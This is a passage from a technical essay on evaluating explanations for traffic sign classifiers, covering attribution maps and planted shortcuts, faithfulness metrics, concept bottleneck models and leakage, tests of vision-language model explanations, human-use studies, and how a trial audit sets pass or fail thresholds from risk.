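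The control is a second network trained on images in which the same squares are assigned at random across all types, so the square carries no information about the type. If swapping the squares does not change this network's answers, its maps should not highlight them. A method that highlights the square for both networks is merely responding to conspicuous objects.

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, built a more natural shortcut into traffic sign images. They generated six datasets, each with 82 sign types, 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images. In three datasets, the signs stood where German traffic rules make them most likely, so a wildlife warning appeared in the countryside and a warning of children in a town. In the other three, the background was random. Within each group, the datasets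 differed in how much the camera angle varied.

The researchers trained three types of network on each dataset and calculated the average share of attribution inside the sign's outline on 16,400 test images. The table shows the results for networks trained on images taken from straight ahead.

| Network | Kernel SHAP, random backgrounds | Kernel SHAP, typical backgrounds | Grad-CAM, random backgrounds | Grad-CAM, typical backgrounds |
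|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 65.9% | 63.3% | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.7% | 61.9% | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| ResNet50 | 74.2% | 73.1% | 91.9% | 90.4% |

In 15 of the 18 comparisons across all camera angles, networks trained with typical backgrounds had less attribution on the sign, as one would expect. The table shows one of the three exceptions, ConvNeXt-Small under Grad-CAM. The two methods also differ on which ConvNeXt network has more attribution on the sign.

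The shortcut had hardly any effect on accuracy. ConvNeXt-Small, trained with typical backgrounds, classified 99.89% of test images correctly with typical backgrounds and 99.80% with random ones. The version trained with random backgrounds also did slightly worse on random ones (99.83% against 99.88%), so the planted correlation accounts for an extra loss of about 0.04 percentage points, or 20 of the 49,200 test images. Kernel SHAP still placed more than a third of the attribution outside the sign for both versions, so an engineer who used that share to measure the danger would badly misjudge it.

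Sielemann and colleagues found a harmless reason for part of the attention to the background. When they trained ConvNeXt-Small only on triangular signs, the share of attention on those signs rose from 58.3% to 65.7%. The boundary between sign and background helps a network distinguish triangles from circles. The researchers conclude that attention to the background is not a fault in itself and that engineers should investigate its cause.

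The study is a weaker test of whether maps can expose a serious shortcut, because the signs were so easy to read that the networks had little need for the background. A yellow square that fully determines the answer would be a fairer test, but maps that reveal it could still miss subtler clues, such as a slight colour cast from one camera, which has no location for a map to mark.

### Metrics that disagree and the pass mark

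Even two reasonable definitions of faithfulness can rank the same maps in opposite order. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for three common criteria, two of which apply to a marked region R. Sufficiency asks whether the region alone supports the answer, and comprehensiveness whether the answer suffers without it. With s for the network's confidence in its original answer,

$$\text{sufficiency loss} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(\text{without } R)$$

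A good map has a low sufficiency loss and high comprehensiveness. Suppose a network identifies a stop sign with 95% confidence. One map highlights the word "STOP", and another highlights the octagonal outline.

| Marked region | Confidence with only this region | Confidence without it | Sufficiency loss | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 60% | 90% | 35 points | 5 points |
| Outline | 40% | 65% | 55 points | 30 points |

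The map that highlights the word scores better on sufficiency, which measures how well the highlighted region alone supports the prediction. The map that highlights the outline scores better on comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the region weakens the prediction, because the network can do without the word as long as the red octagon is visible. Both maps are accurate, but about different aspects of what the network uses.

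Such disagreement is common in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. It recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. That is good advice for research, but an auditor with conflicting scores still has to decide whether the model passes.

Shanklin and colleagues want auditors to justify the metric by the purpose of the explanation. Auditors have to state what the map is meant to show about the model, which altered images could disprove it and how to combine the results. For a sign recogniser, the claim might be that the background does not matter. Images with other real backgrounds test this claim much more directly than images with blacked-out regions. An average over all images may be suitable for comparing two models, but a safety requirement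 should also set a limit for the sign types with the worst results.

A general pass mark such as "80% of the attribution on the sign" cannot work. Of the six networks in Sielemann and colleagues' table, three would pass with Grad-CAM and none with Kernel SHAP, although all six are more than 99.7% accurate. The researchers also found that finer regions lowered the Kernel SHAP share, so a supplier could change whether a model passes by changing the size of the regions. Auditors who use Grad-CAM on a sign classifier therefore need to fix the layer, the outline and the method of adding up scores before they see any results. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) similarly recommends that users of RISE report the number and size of the masks and compare the maps with those of other methods.

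A threshold would be easier to defend if engineers derived it from planted shortcuts. They could train ten recognisers with a shortcut and ten without, and check whether any threshold separates the two groups. If none does, the method is unsuitable for judging whether a recogniser uses that kind of shortcut.

### Maps that change while the answer stays the same

Two photographs of a stop sign may look identical to a person and get the same answer from the network but have quite different maps. Engineers can search for the worst case in the same way as for adversarial examples. With E(x) for the map of image x and ε for the largest permitted change, they look for

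$$\max_{x'} \; \|E(x') - E(x)\| \quad \text{with} \quad \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; f(x') = f(x)$$

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm for this search. The algorithm generates many altered images, keeps those closest to the goal, and recombines and changes them over many rounds. *SAFARI* also estimates how likely random changes are to produce a misleading map. Because such maps are rare, it breaks the event into steps that are easier to observe. For example, a one-in-a-million event could consist of six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten.

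An unstable map can still be faithful, because the map should change if the network switches from using the word to using the outline. Stability alone doesn't make a map useful either, since a fixed blob in the centre would be perfectly stable. Stability tests are most useful when maps serve as evidence, because someone could exploit an unstable method to manipulate them. Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier papers that demonstrate such manipulation.

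Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose a single number for interpretability, which they define in the same way as an error rate:

$$I = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{explanation of } x \text{ agrees with a person's}\big]\cdot Op(x)$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 if the network's explanation is consistent with a person's explanation of the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the probability of meeting the input x in use. If the explanations agree in 98% of dry daytime images, 90% of rainy ones and 80% of night images, and these conditions make up 70%, 20% and 10% of driving, then I is 94.6%.

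This definition lets engineers apply the statistics they already use for errors. The paper suggests first proving, for a set of images, that the explanation stays the same under small changes. The share of the input space that these proofs cover gives an initial estimate of I, which engineers then update with data from the road. However, the paper only sketches this proposal and does not apply it to a network.

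The measure is also misleading if the maps are unfaithful. A method that always marked the sign would show 100% agreement with people, even for a network that used only the trees. Engineers would have to establish faithfulness, for example with planted shortcuts, before they could treat agreement with people as evidence about the model.

### Attribution maps as a debugging tool

A sceptic could accept that some maps are faithful but argue that they don't belong in a safety case. A background test directly measures a model's dependence on the background, whereas a map needs its own validation, and the metrics for doing so give conflicting results. People also tend to believe a map that matches their expectations, which Picard and colleagues describe as a confirmation bias. Even a correct reading of the map may not matter for safety. Sehwag and colleagues found that more powerful networks were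 more influenced by backgrounds but better at recognising objects after the background had changed.

The argument for attribution maps is that they help engineers choose which features to test. Grad-CAM takes a fraction of a second per image, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps closely resembled those from occlusion. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map showed that the evidence for "cow" came from the one black sheep, which suggested that the training data contained too few black sheep. An engineer can check that explanation by counting the training images of black sheep and adding more.

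For debugging, I find the defence more convincing because the two possible mistakes have such different consequences. If a map wrongly highlights the trees, the engineers run one unnecessary background test. If it wrongly highlights the sign, it does no extra harm as long as they never treat such a map as proof that the model is sound. The sceptic is right about the verdict on the model, because there a reassuring map would have to count as evidence.

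*PeRFception* (2022) combines the two kinds of evidence. Maps from a later version of Grad-CAM indicated that a classifier trained on an existing set of object images often relied on the background in outdoor scenes. The researchers built a dataset with artificially varied backgrounds, and the maps of a classifier trained on it centred on the objects. They measured accuracy to decide how often to vary the background. Varying it half of the time improved accuracy, but varying it every time did not.

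## Explanations in concepts and words, and whether people can use them

An explanation such as "red, octagon, the word STOP" names features that a heat map of the same sign does not identify, and engineers can check each one separately.

### A stop sign in a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. A neural network first gives the image a score from 0 to 1 for each concept on a human-written list. The second stage, often a weighted sum, calculates the class from these scores alone. Training therefore requires concept labels as well as class labels.

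Suppose a model has to distinguish stop signs from no-entry signs, which are round and red with a white bar. Its second stage calculates

$$\text{stop} = \text{red} + 2\cdot\text{octagon} + 3\cdot\text{word}, \qquad \text{no entry} = \text{red} + 2\cdot\text{round} + 3\cdot\text{bar}$$

A strip of snow lies across a stop sign. The first stage returns scores of 0.9 for red, 0.3 for octagon, 0.4 for the word STOP, 0.7 for round and 0.6 for the white bar, so the model classifies the sign as "no entry". An engineer can then replace a concept score with its true value and recalculate the answer, which is called an intervention.

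| Correction | Stop | No entry | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 4.1 | No entry |
| Red, from 0.9 to 1 | 2.8 | 4.2 | No entry |
| Word STOP, from 0.4 to 1 | 4.5 | 4.1 | Stop |
| White bar, from 0.6 to 0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | Stop |

Correcting the word or the bar fixes the answer, while correcting the colour leaves it unchanged, which is correct because both signs are red. Across a test set, accuracy should rise as engineers correct more concepts.

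Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways of training the two stages. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concepts. In joint training, both stages learn together by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept},j}$$

where a small λ gives the concepts little weight. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, an ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of test images, a joint bottleneck 19.9% and an independent one 24.0%. On knee X-rays graded from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with a very small λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

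The bottlenecks also handled misleading backgrounds clearly better than the ordinary network, but still did very poorly. When Koh and colleagues placed each species on its own type of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network was wrong on 62.7% of images and the bottlenecks on 48% to 50%.

These interventions used the true concept values, which a real corrector may get wrong. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulated expert and a language model as correctors, using generated pictures of robots. Both were right about the concepts about 80% of the time. The expert achieved 42% of the possible gain in accuracy, but the language model achieved only 11% because its errors were concentrated on the concept that most often needed correcting.

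### Leakage

Accuracy can fall after a correction because of leakage, where concept scores carry information beyond the concept they are named after. For example, a jointly trained sign model might give "red" a score of 0.99 for stop signs and 0.90 for no-entry signs. A person would read both scores as "red", but the second stage can use the difference to distinguish the signs. Setting both scores to 1 removes that difference.

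Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a predicted concept ĉᵢ reveals about the class y than the true concept cᵢ does:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another, and H(y) is the entropy of the class. If half the images show stop signs and half show no-entry signs, H(y) is 1 bit. True redness gives no information about the class, but the scores 0.99 and 0.90 identify it exactly, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A companion score measures how much information the concepts give about each other.

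Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on generated images of simple shapes, and both predicted every concept and class correctly. When the researchers inserted the true concepts, one model lost no accuracy, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of what its second stage could have reached if trained on them. Across eight test settings, the correlation between this shortfall and the leakage score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. A drop in accuracy after correction is therefore a useful warning, but its absence does not rule out leakage.

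The leakage score is an estimate. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their information-based measure depended on the classifier they used to calculate it.

Skirzyński and colleagues also used a simpler check that needs no true concept labels. They rounded the model's own concept scores to 0 or 1 and fed them back into the second stage. Rounding keeps the yes-or-no answers the same, so a fall in accuracy means the model was using the decimals. For models trained on automatically produced concepts, rounding lowered accuracy by a similar amount to correcting the concepts. Correction lowered one such bottleneck's accuracy at distinguishing two types of robot from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

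Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is benign, although most researchers want to eliminate it. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model that relies strictly on an incomplete list cannot be accurate. For instance, a list with only "round", "red border" and "number" cannot distinguish a 30 speed-limit sign from an 80 one. In the robot example, when the concept list lacked some foot shapes, the model correctly classified only 77% of robots with those shapes even after every correction, compared with 92% of the others.

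This defence is weaker for traffic signs than for birds or diseases, because regulations specify each sign's shape, colours and symbols. Engineers can write a nearly complete list of concepts, round each one to yes or no, and train the second stage independently, which rules out leakage by construction. The first stage can still learn shortcuts, so engineers also have to test each concept on new backgrounds.

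### Concepts in networks trained without them

Most existing recognisers have no concept layer. For these, engineers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the activity in one of the network's hidden layers. The direction in which the probe's score rises is a concept activation vector. In the TCAV test, engineers calculate for each image of a class whether a small step in this direction would raise the class score. If it would for 90 of 100 stop-sign images, the TCAV score for "octagon" is 0.9. They repeat the calculation with vectors from random images, because even a meaningless direction can produce a high score by chance.

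Probes are less accurate than a trained bottleneck. In the bird experiment by Koh and colleagues, the probes got 9.3% of concepts wrong and the bottlenecks about 3%. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it.

In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) applied probes to GTSRB. They wrote rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign" and used the PGD attack to find small image changes that break a rule. After such a change, the probes might still detect red and octagonal while the network no longer classifies the image as a stop sign. They also added a shortcut by pasting a small coloured rectangle for each class into the images. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed and false identifications (1 is perfect), for a vision transformer trained with this shortcut.

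| Retraining | F1 on original data | F1 on images altered by PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 0.000 |
| With ordinary PGD images | 0.926 | 0.885 |
| With rule-breaking images | 0.939 | 0.676 |

Retraining with either kind of image largely removed the dependence on the rectangle. The rule-breaking images reduced it slightly more but protected much less against ordinary attacks. Dankworth and colleagues also warn against measuring sound reasoning by the share of rules satisfied. If the probes never output "octagonal", the network satisfies the stop-sign rule on every image, even if it relies only on the rectangle.

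Prototype networks explain an answer by comparing parts of the image with stored examples from training. An explanation might be "this corner resembles that corner of a known stop sign". The features that make the two patches look alike to a person may not be the ones that produced the network's similarity score. Engineers can check this by changing the patch's colour, shape and texture one at a time and recording how far the score falls.

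Sparse autoencoders do not need a list of concepts. They rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. People then name each feature by looking at the images that activate it most. This naming needs its own test. For a different kind of concept model, *FaCT* (2025) tested whether 260 learned concepts were interpretable by asking 38 people questions about them, with each concept illustrated by its ten most strongly activating images. A feature that people can name may still be irrelevant to the model's answer, so engineers also have to switch it off and see whether the answer changes.

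### Reasons in sentences

A vision-language model can name a sign and give a reason in ordinary language. *SignReasoner* (2026), for example, describes a sign's colours, shapes and patterns and explains its meaning. It was trained partly on 5,000 sign images with descriptions that another model drafted. A model can learn from such data how people usually describe a stop sign without using the features they describe to recognise one. In *Cross-domain Few-shot In-context Learning for Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a GPT-4 model correctly described a stop sign as octagonal and red with white letters, but the prompt already included the sign's name.

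To test a stated reason, researchers change the feature it mentions. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, a benchmark from Mercedes-Benz, do this in four steps:

1. They ask the model a question about an image, then ask it to explain its answer.
2. A language model picks out the visual features in the explanation, such as the octagonal shape of a stop sign.
3. An image editor changes that feature, and software checks that the rest of the image has stayed largely the same.
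4. They ask the model again, and a second use of a language model judges whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited image.

If the edited sign is round but still reads STOP, "stop sign" may remain a reasonable answer, but the explanation fails if it still mentions an octagon.

The benchmark has 300 image-question pairs, including 80 from driving scenes. The shares in the table are for all 300 pairs. The first two columns of results cover the first edit, and the last combines up to two successive edits.

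| Model | Answer fits | Explanation fits | Both fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 61% | 60% |
| GLM-4.6V | 67% | 62% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65% | 51% | 47% |
| Pixtral-12B | 58% | 50% | 47% |
| Gemma3-27B | 62% | 46% | 44% |

Even the best model failed in 40% of cases. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better. The scores also depend on which language model extracts the features and judges the answers. Using a different one lowered Gemini's score from 60% to 54%, while changing the image editor moved it by only one point. A requirement such as "at least 60%" would therefore have to specify that language model.

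A failure can mean that the model relied on expectation or that it misperceived the edited image. A pass means only that these edits revealed no inconsistency, and Ding and colleagues do not claim that it reveals the model's internal reasoning. They ask for the explanation after the answer, so the text of the explanation cannot have influenced that answer. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), the model writes its reasoning first and answers with that text in its context, so the reasoning can influence the answer, although it may not.

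### What people do with explanations

A faithful explanation can still be of no help to its reader. One way to measure its usefulness is to ask people to predict the model's output. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants first study images with the model's explanations and predictions. They then see new images without explanations or predictions and predict the model's output.

If a sign recogniser is right 99% of the time, a participant in this test who just names the correct sign will predict 99% of the model's outputs without understanding anything about it. The test set should contain many signs that the model misclassifies, and a control group should study the same examples without explanations.

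Other experiments measure whether explanations improve people's decisions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. In the first, 363 people each classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The model was wrong on two of the ten, and participants received no feedback.

| Support | Participants' accuracy |
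|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Model's answer | 81% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% |
| Answer and concepts that participants could change | 83% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three kinds of support, so the explanations had no demonstrable overall benefit over the answer alone. They did help when the model was wrong. Participants who saw fixed concepts classified 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. A safety engineer would want this effect, but the evidence is thin because each group made only about 180 such judgements and the result was barely significant (p = 0.047).

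In the second study, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models can outperform both unaided people and unexplained answers, but only when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively change them. Wrongly detected concepts may also reduce trust in the model.

Asking people whether they found an explanation helpful is a poor substitute for such measurements. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) surveyed 32 participants about products that a model had inspected for defects. An explanation that people found helpful counted as effective if they judged the model's prediction correctly and as misleading if they judged it wrongly. Among 582 responses, the concept model had the lowest rate of misleading explanations, at 3.1%.

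Persuasive explanations can do harm. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes experiments in which rule-based or example-based explanations often made people rely more on a model's predictions, including the wrong ones. It also cites a study of 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well the system performed.

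### The developer, the auditor and the driver

Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues (2025) want developers, regulators and users to be able to interpret AI decisions. Their report, *D6.3 Lessons learned and policy recommendations*, comes from the EU project AITHENA on automated mobility. If one of these groups can interpret a decision, that is only weak evidence that the others can. The tests in the table are suggestions based on the experiments above.

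| Person | Decision | Useful explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to change in the data or model | Concept scores for groups of misread signs | Share of planted faults found, with and without explanations |
| Auditor | Whether to accept the manufacturer's claims | Results of edits and corrections on images the auditor chose | Share of sound and faulty recognisers judged correctly |
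| Driver | Whether to follow the displayed limit now | A very short message, such as "sign partly covered" | Wrong limits rejected and right ones followed in a simulator |

Developers can use imperfect concept scores for debugging, just as they can use heat maps. For example, if snow-covered stop signs often trigger the concept "white bar", developers know which images to add to the training data.

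Because the manufacturer may have selected the most convincing examples, an auditor should choose the images and repeat the edits independently. An earlier version of the Mercedes-Benz method, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar's *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), produces audit records showing which of the model's cited features failed the test. To test whether auditors can use such records, researchers could again compare recognisers with and without planted shortcuts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby et al. (2025) made a similar comparison with lay people, giving some groups an accurate model and others an inaccurate one.

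The conditions that Bogani and colleagues identified are mostly absent for drivers. People can read a stop sign easily, and they can't adjust concept scores while driving at 50 km/h. The explanation "red, octagon, the word STOP" doesn't help a driver who can see the sign, and a driver who missed it needs the warning more than the reasons. A message that the system is uncertain could still help if it makes drivers check the road when the displayed limit is wrong. The simulator test should also measure how long drivers look away from the road to read the message, because it could improve their judgement of the display but make them slower to brake.

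## From measurements to a pass or fail verdict

An auditor has to use error rates and heat maps to decide whether a traffic sign classifier may go into a car. In 2023, the car supplier ZF, the testing company TÜViT and the German security office BSI published a trial audit of one such classifier. It failed on robustness and passed on explanations.

### Fifty requirements and three steps

According to BSI (2023), the important automotive regulations largely lack AI-specific features. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues) therefore rewords the AI-relevant parts of existing safety and security standards as 50 requirements. These cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation, but not fairness or privacy.

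The catalogue takes its grading from ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which gives each hazard a level from ASIL A (lowest risk) to ASIL D (highest). The level depends on how often the hazard can arise, how well someone can control it and how severe the injuries could be. For each level, the catalogue marks a requirement as highly recommended, recommended or not recommended. The three requirements in the published trial are highly recommended at all four levels, so the auditor can apply them differently to a dashboard display and to automatic braking only through the numbers they fill in.

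Alagarswamy and colleagues compared ten driving functions and chose the traffic sign assistant because it was simple to test, although they rated its safety relevance as low. They trained a common network, ResNet-18, on the German benchmark GTSRB without adding altered images. The audit then followed three steps for each requirement:

1. Choose the parameters, such as a threshold, and justify them.
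2. Describe the procedure, which can be a measurement or a review of documents.
3. Give a verdict of pass or fail.

| Requirement | Parameters | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | More than 90% accuracy in heavy rain | About 79% on 2,580 images | Fail |
| Same requirement | More than 90% accuracy under a PGD attack | About 21% | Fail |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | None | Three separate sets, split before training | Pass |
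| Explanations help compare the network with its intended design | Decision depends on the sign's figure, colour and/or shape | Grad-CAM maps highlight the centre of the image | Pass |

### Two failures against an illustrative threshold

The 79% comes from a sample, so its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.79 \cdot 0.21}{2580}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points. The threshold is 11 points away. Even if the sample were worth only 421 independent cases, the number of physical signs in the GTSRB test set, the margin would be 3.9 points. Chance therefore does not explain the failure.

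The choice of threshold could change the verdict. The network's 79% accuracy in simulated rain fell short of the 90% threshold set by Alagarswamy and colleagues, but it would have passed at 75%. They call the 90% an example, assuming this is reliable enough for an assistance system in Germany, where heavy rain is common. They generated the rain with an image-processing library and want experts to assess whether its drops are realistic. They also give no accuracy for clear weather, so the 79% does not show how many errors the rain caused.

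An average is also a weak test of a "worst-case error", because an average of 79% could include a sign type that the network classifies correctly only half of the time. The 2,580 images probably consist of 60 for each of the 43 sign types, so the margin of error for a single type is about ten points.

The attack result is harder to interpret because the permitted change is given as 0.3, with no norm or pixel scale. If every pixel value could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit would be about 77 brightness levels out of 255, nearly ten times the usual 8. An undefended network would normally get almost nothing right under such an attack, so the 21% accuracy suggests a weak search or a different norm. The verdict is the same in either case, because a stronger attack could only lower the accuracy.

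*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), which describes the certification work of the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA, sets three conditions for a sound verdict. Someone must define the distribution of inputs in the application, derive the minimum performance from the risk, and test the final model on independent random samples. The rain test met none of these conditions. It served its purpose of showing that an auditor can carry out the procedure, but we can conclude little about any real car from its verdict.

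Auditors also need to fix the threshold in advance, or a manufacturer whose network reaches 79% can argue for 75%.

### What counts as independent data

To check the data requirement, the auditors read the documentation and code, and found that the developers had split the images into three separate sets before training. Alagarswamy and colleagues add that images from one video scene must not end up in different sets. This rule matters for GTSRB because its training images come in series of 30 per physical sign. If engineers set aside a random 20% of these images for evaluation, the chance that all 30 images of a sign end up in the same set is about 0.1%. Nearly every sign would then appear in both sets, even though the sets have no images in common.

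Such a split would satisfy a looser definition from PRISSMA, a French research project on approving automated vehicles that ran from 2021 to 2024. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, sets out the project's requirements and defines two databases as independent if data from one do not appear in the other. An auditor of a sign recogniser should apply the stricter rule and ask for a list of the physical signs or recording locations in each set.

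### An explanation check that could fail

The explanation requirement set no numerical threshold. The auditors looked at Grad-CAM maps for 60 random images of each sign type and passed the network because the maps highlighted the centre of the image. GTSRB's crops are centred on the sign, so a map that highlighted the same central blob in every image would also have passed. The words "and/or" weaken the requirement further, because a network that used only the colour of the sign would comply.

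Alagarswamy and colleagues mention that an automatic test could check how much background information the network uses. The table restates this idea, with invented numbers, as a requirement that a network can fail.

| Part | Requirement that can fail |
|---|---|
| Property | The answer depends on the sign and not on the background |
| Metric | Share of signs whose answer changes on at least one of 20 new backgrounds |
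| Threshold | Below 1%, at 99% confidence |
| Conditions | Daylight, sign fully visible, backgrounds from towns, forests and motorways |
| Test | 459 different signs that the network reads correctly, each pasted onto all 20 backgrounds |
| Verdict | Pass if no answer changes, otherwise fail |

A second test can replace the "and/or". Engineers change the 3 on a 30 speed limit sign to an 8 and leave the ring unchanged. The network must then output "speed limit 80", which it cannot do from colour and shape alone.

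Auditors who want to keep the heat maps first have to validate them on images whose correct map is known. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) creates such images by placing six geometric shapes on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes use the same mix of backgrounds, so the background does not help identify the class, and any attribution to it is an error.

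For traffic signs, the planted-shortcut test could use the 105,500 images of *Synset Signset Germany*. Ten networks would be trained on random backgrounds and ten on backgrounds that give away the sign type. Auditors would accept Grad-CAM as evidence only if all ten networks in the first group had a larger share of attribution on the sign than all ten in the second. If the maps were uninformative, the probability of this would be 1 in 184,756. The audited network would pass if its share were at least as high as the lowest in the first group. All 21 networks need the same architecture, since the share also varies between architectures.

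### Deriving the threshold from the risk

A defensible threshold starts with the harm that the whole vehicle may cause. Régnier and colleagues require the manufacturer to state such an objective and give two examples: at most one death per ten million hours of operation, or 275 million miles without a death. For missed stop signs, the calculation could then be

$$p_{\max} = \frac{a\,R}{N\,h\,b}$$

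Here R is the permitted number of deaths per hour, a is the share of R allotted to missed stop signs, and N is the number of stop signs per hour. The chance that the rest of the car fails to detect a missed sign is b, and the chance that an undetected miss leads to a death is h. The result, p_max, is the highest acceptable share of stop signs that the recogniser misses completely.

Suppose R is one in ten million, a is 1%, the car passes two stop signs per hour, and one unnoticed miss in 10,000 is fatal. The result then depends on whether the car also has a map that shows the stop signs.

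| Backup | b | Highest acceptable miss rate | Signs to test without an error, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.0005% | About 921,000 |
| Map that catches 90% of misses | 10% | 0.005% | About 92,100 |
| Map that catches 99% of misses | 1% | 0.05% | About 9,200 |

With the map, the recogniser needs a test only a hundredth as large, but engineers then have to prove that the map works. To show that it catches 99% of misses, they must check it on 459 stop signs that the camera missed, and it must catch every one. Testing the map on stop signs in general is not enough, because it could be least reliable for the signs that the camera misses. For example, a temporary sign at roadworks may both look unusual to the camera and be absent from the map.

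The 90% threshold for heavy rain allows an error rate of 10% in those conditions. If heavy rain makes up 1% of driving, that adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate. This may be acceptable for a dashboard display, but for missed stop signs it would be twice the total allowed in the last row of the table.

In the calculation, a is the least well-supported number, because there is no agreed way to divide the permitted risk. Régnier and colleagues state that no method exists for allocating a global objective to different parts of a route, and dividing it among different kinds of error is no easier. Engineers can still publish their assumptions and show how the threshold changes with each one. Reducing a from 1% to 0.5%, for example, halves the acceptable miss rate and doubles the size of the test.

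### How many signs to test

A test that allows no errors needs the fewest signs, but it also rejects many good models. With 459 signs, a model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 10% chance of passing, although that rate is half the 1% limit. A larger test that allows some errors is fairer to the manufacturer and protects the public equally well.

| Test of an error rate below 1%, at 99% confidence | Signs | Errors permitted | True error rate at which a model passes nine times out of ten |
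|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 459 | 0 | 0.023% |
| Larger | About 2,010 | 10 | 0.35% |

Repeated attempts weaken both tests. A model whose true error rate is exactly 1% has about a 1% chance of passing a single attempt, but if the manufacturer may try ten times with new samples, the chance of at least one pass rises to almost 10%. If the sample stays the same, developers can train the model on the signs it got wrong. Régnier and colleagues therefore want the certification data kept secret from the supplier, and they require that an independent party be able to repeat an evaluation and get the same result.

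For a whole vehicle, the amount of driving required soon becomes impractical. The 275 million miles would show, at 95% confidence, a death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, about the rate for human drivers in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Régnier and colleagues expect manufacturers to do much of this testing in simulation. The results would then depend on the simulator's accuracy, so they ask for it to be validated against real vehicles on test tracks or on the intended route.

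Their document also shows how easily such a requirement can go wrong. It converts 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles into 0.0000069 deaths per kilometre, which is a thousand times too high. A test based on that figure would require about 434,000 kilometres without a death, when the correct distance is about 440 million.

### Reading a sign and obeying it

The risk calculation assumes that a car obeys every sign it recognises. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption. It evaluates planners, the programs that choose a car's path and speed, in 5,800 simulated scenes on real road layouts, covering 34 signs. The planners receive the signs as data, so recognition errors do not affect the results.

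A run counts as successful if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Eight standard planners succeeded in only 2.9% to 9.0% of runs. These rates would be higher in ordinary traffic, because the researchers designed the scenes to provoke violations, for instance by making the forbidden road the shortest route. The standard planners also had no explicit access to the traffic rules.

Smirnova and colleagues then compared success with the metrics researchers normally use for planners. The table shows rank correlations across nine planners (the eight standard ones and one trained to follow signs). "Routing" covers signs such as "no entry" and "no left turn".

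| Conventional metric | Correlation with success, all signs | Correlation with success, routing signs |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | −0.20 | +0.81 |
| Share of destinations reached | −0.23 | +0.81 |
| Efficiency | −0.75 | +0.49 |
| Collision rate | −0.93 | +0.07 |

Planners with fewer collisions did better overall, but the collision rate is almost useless for judging whether a planner obeys routing signs, because a car can drive the wrong way down an empty one-way street without hitting anything. The planner CaRL had the best driving score of the eight standard planners and reached the most destinations, but it had the lowest success rate.

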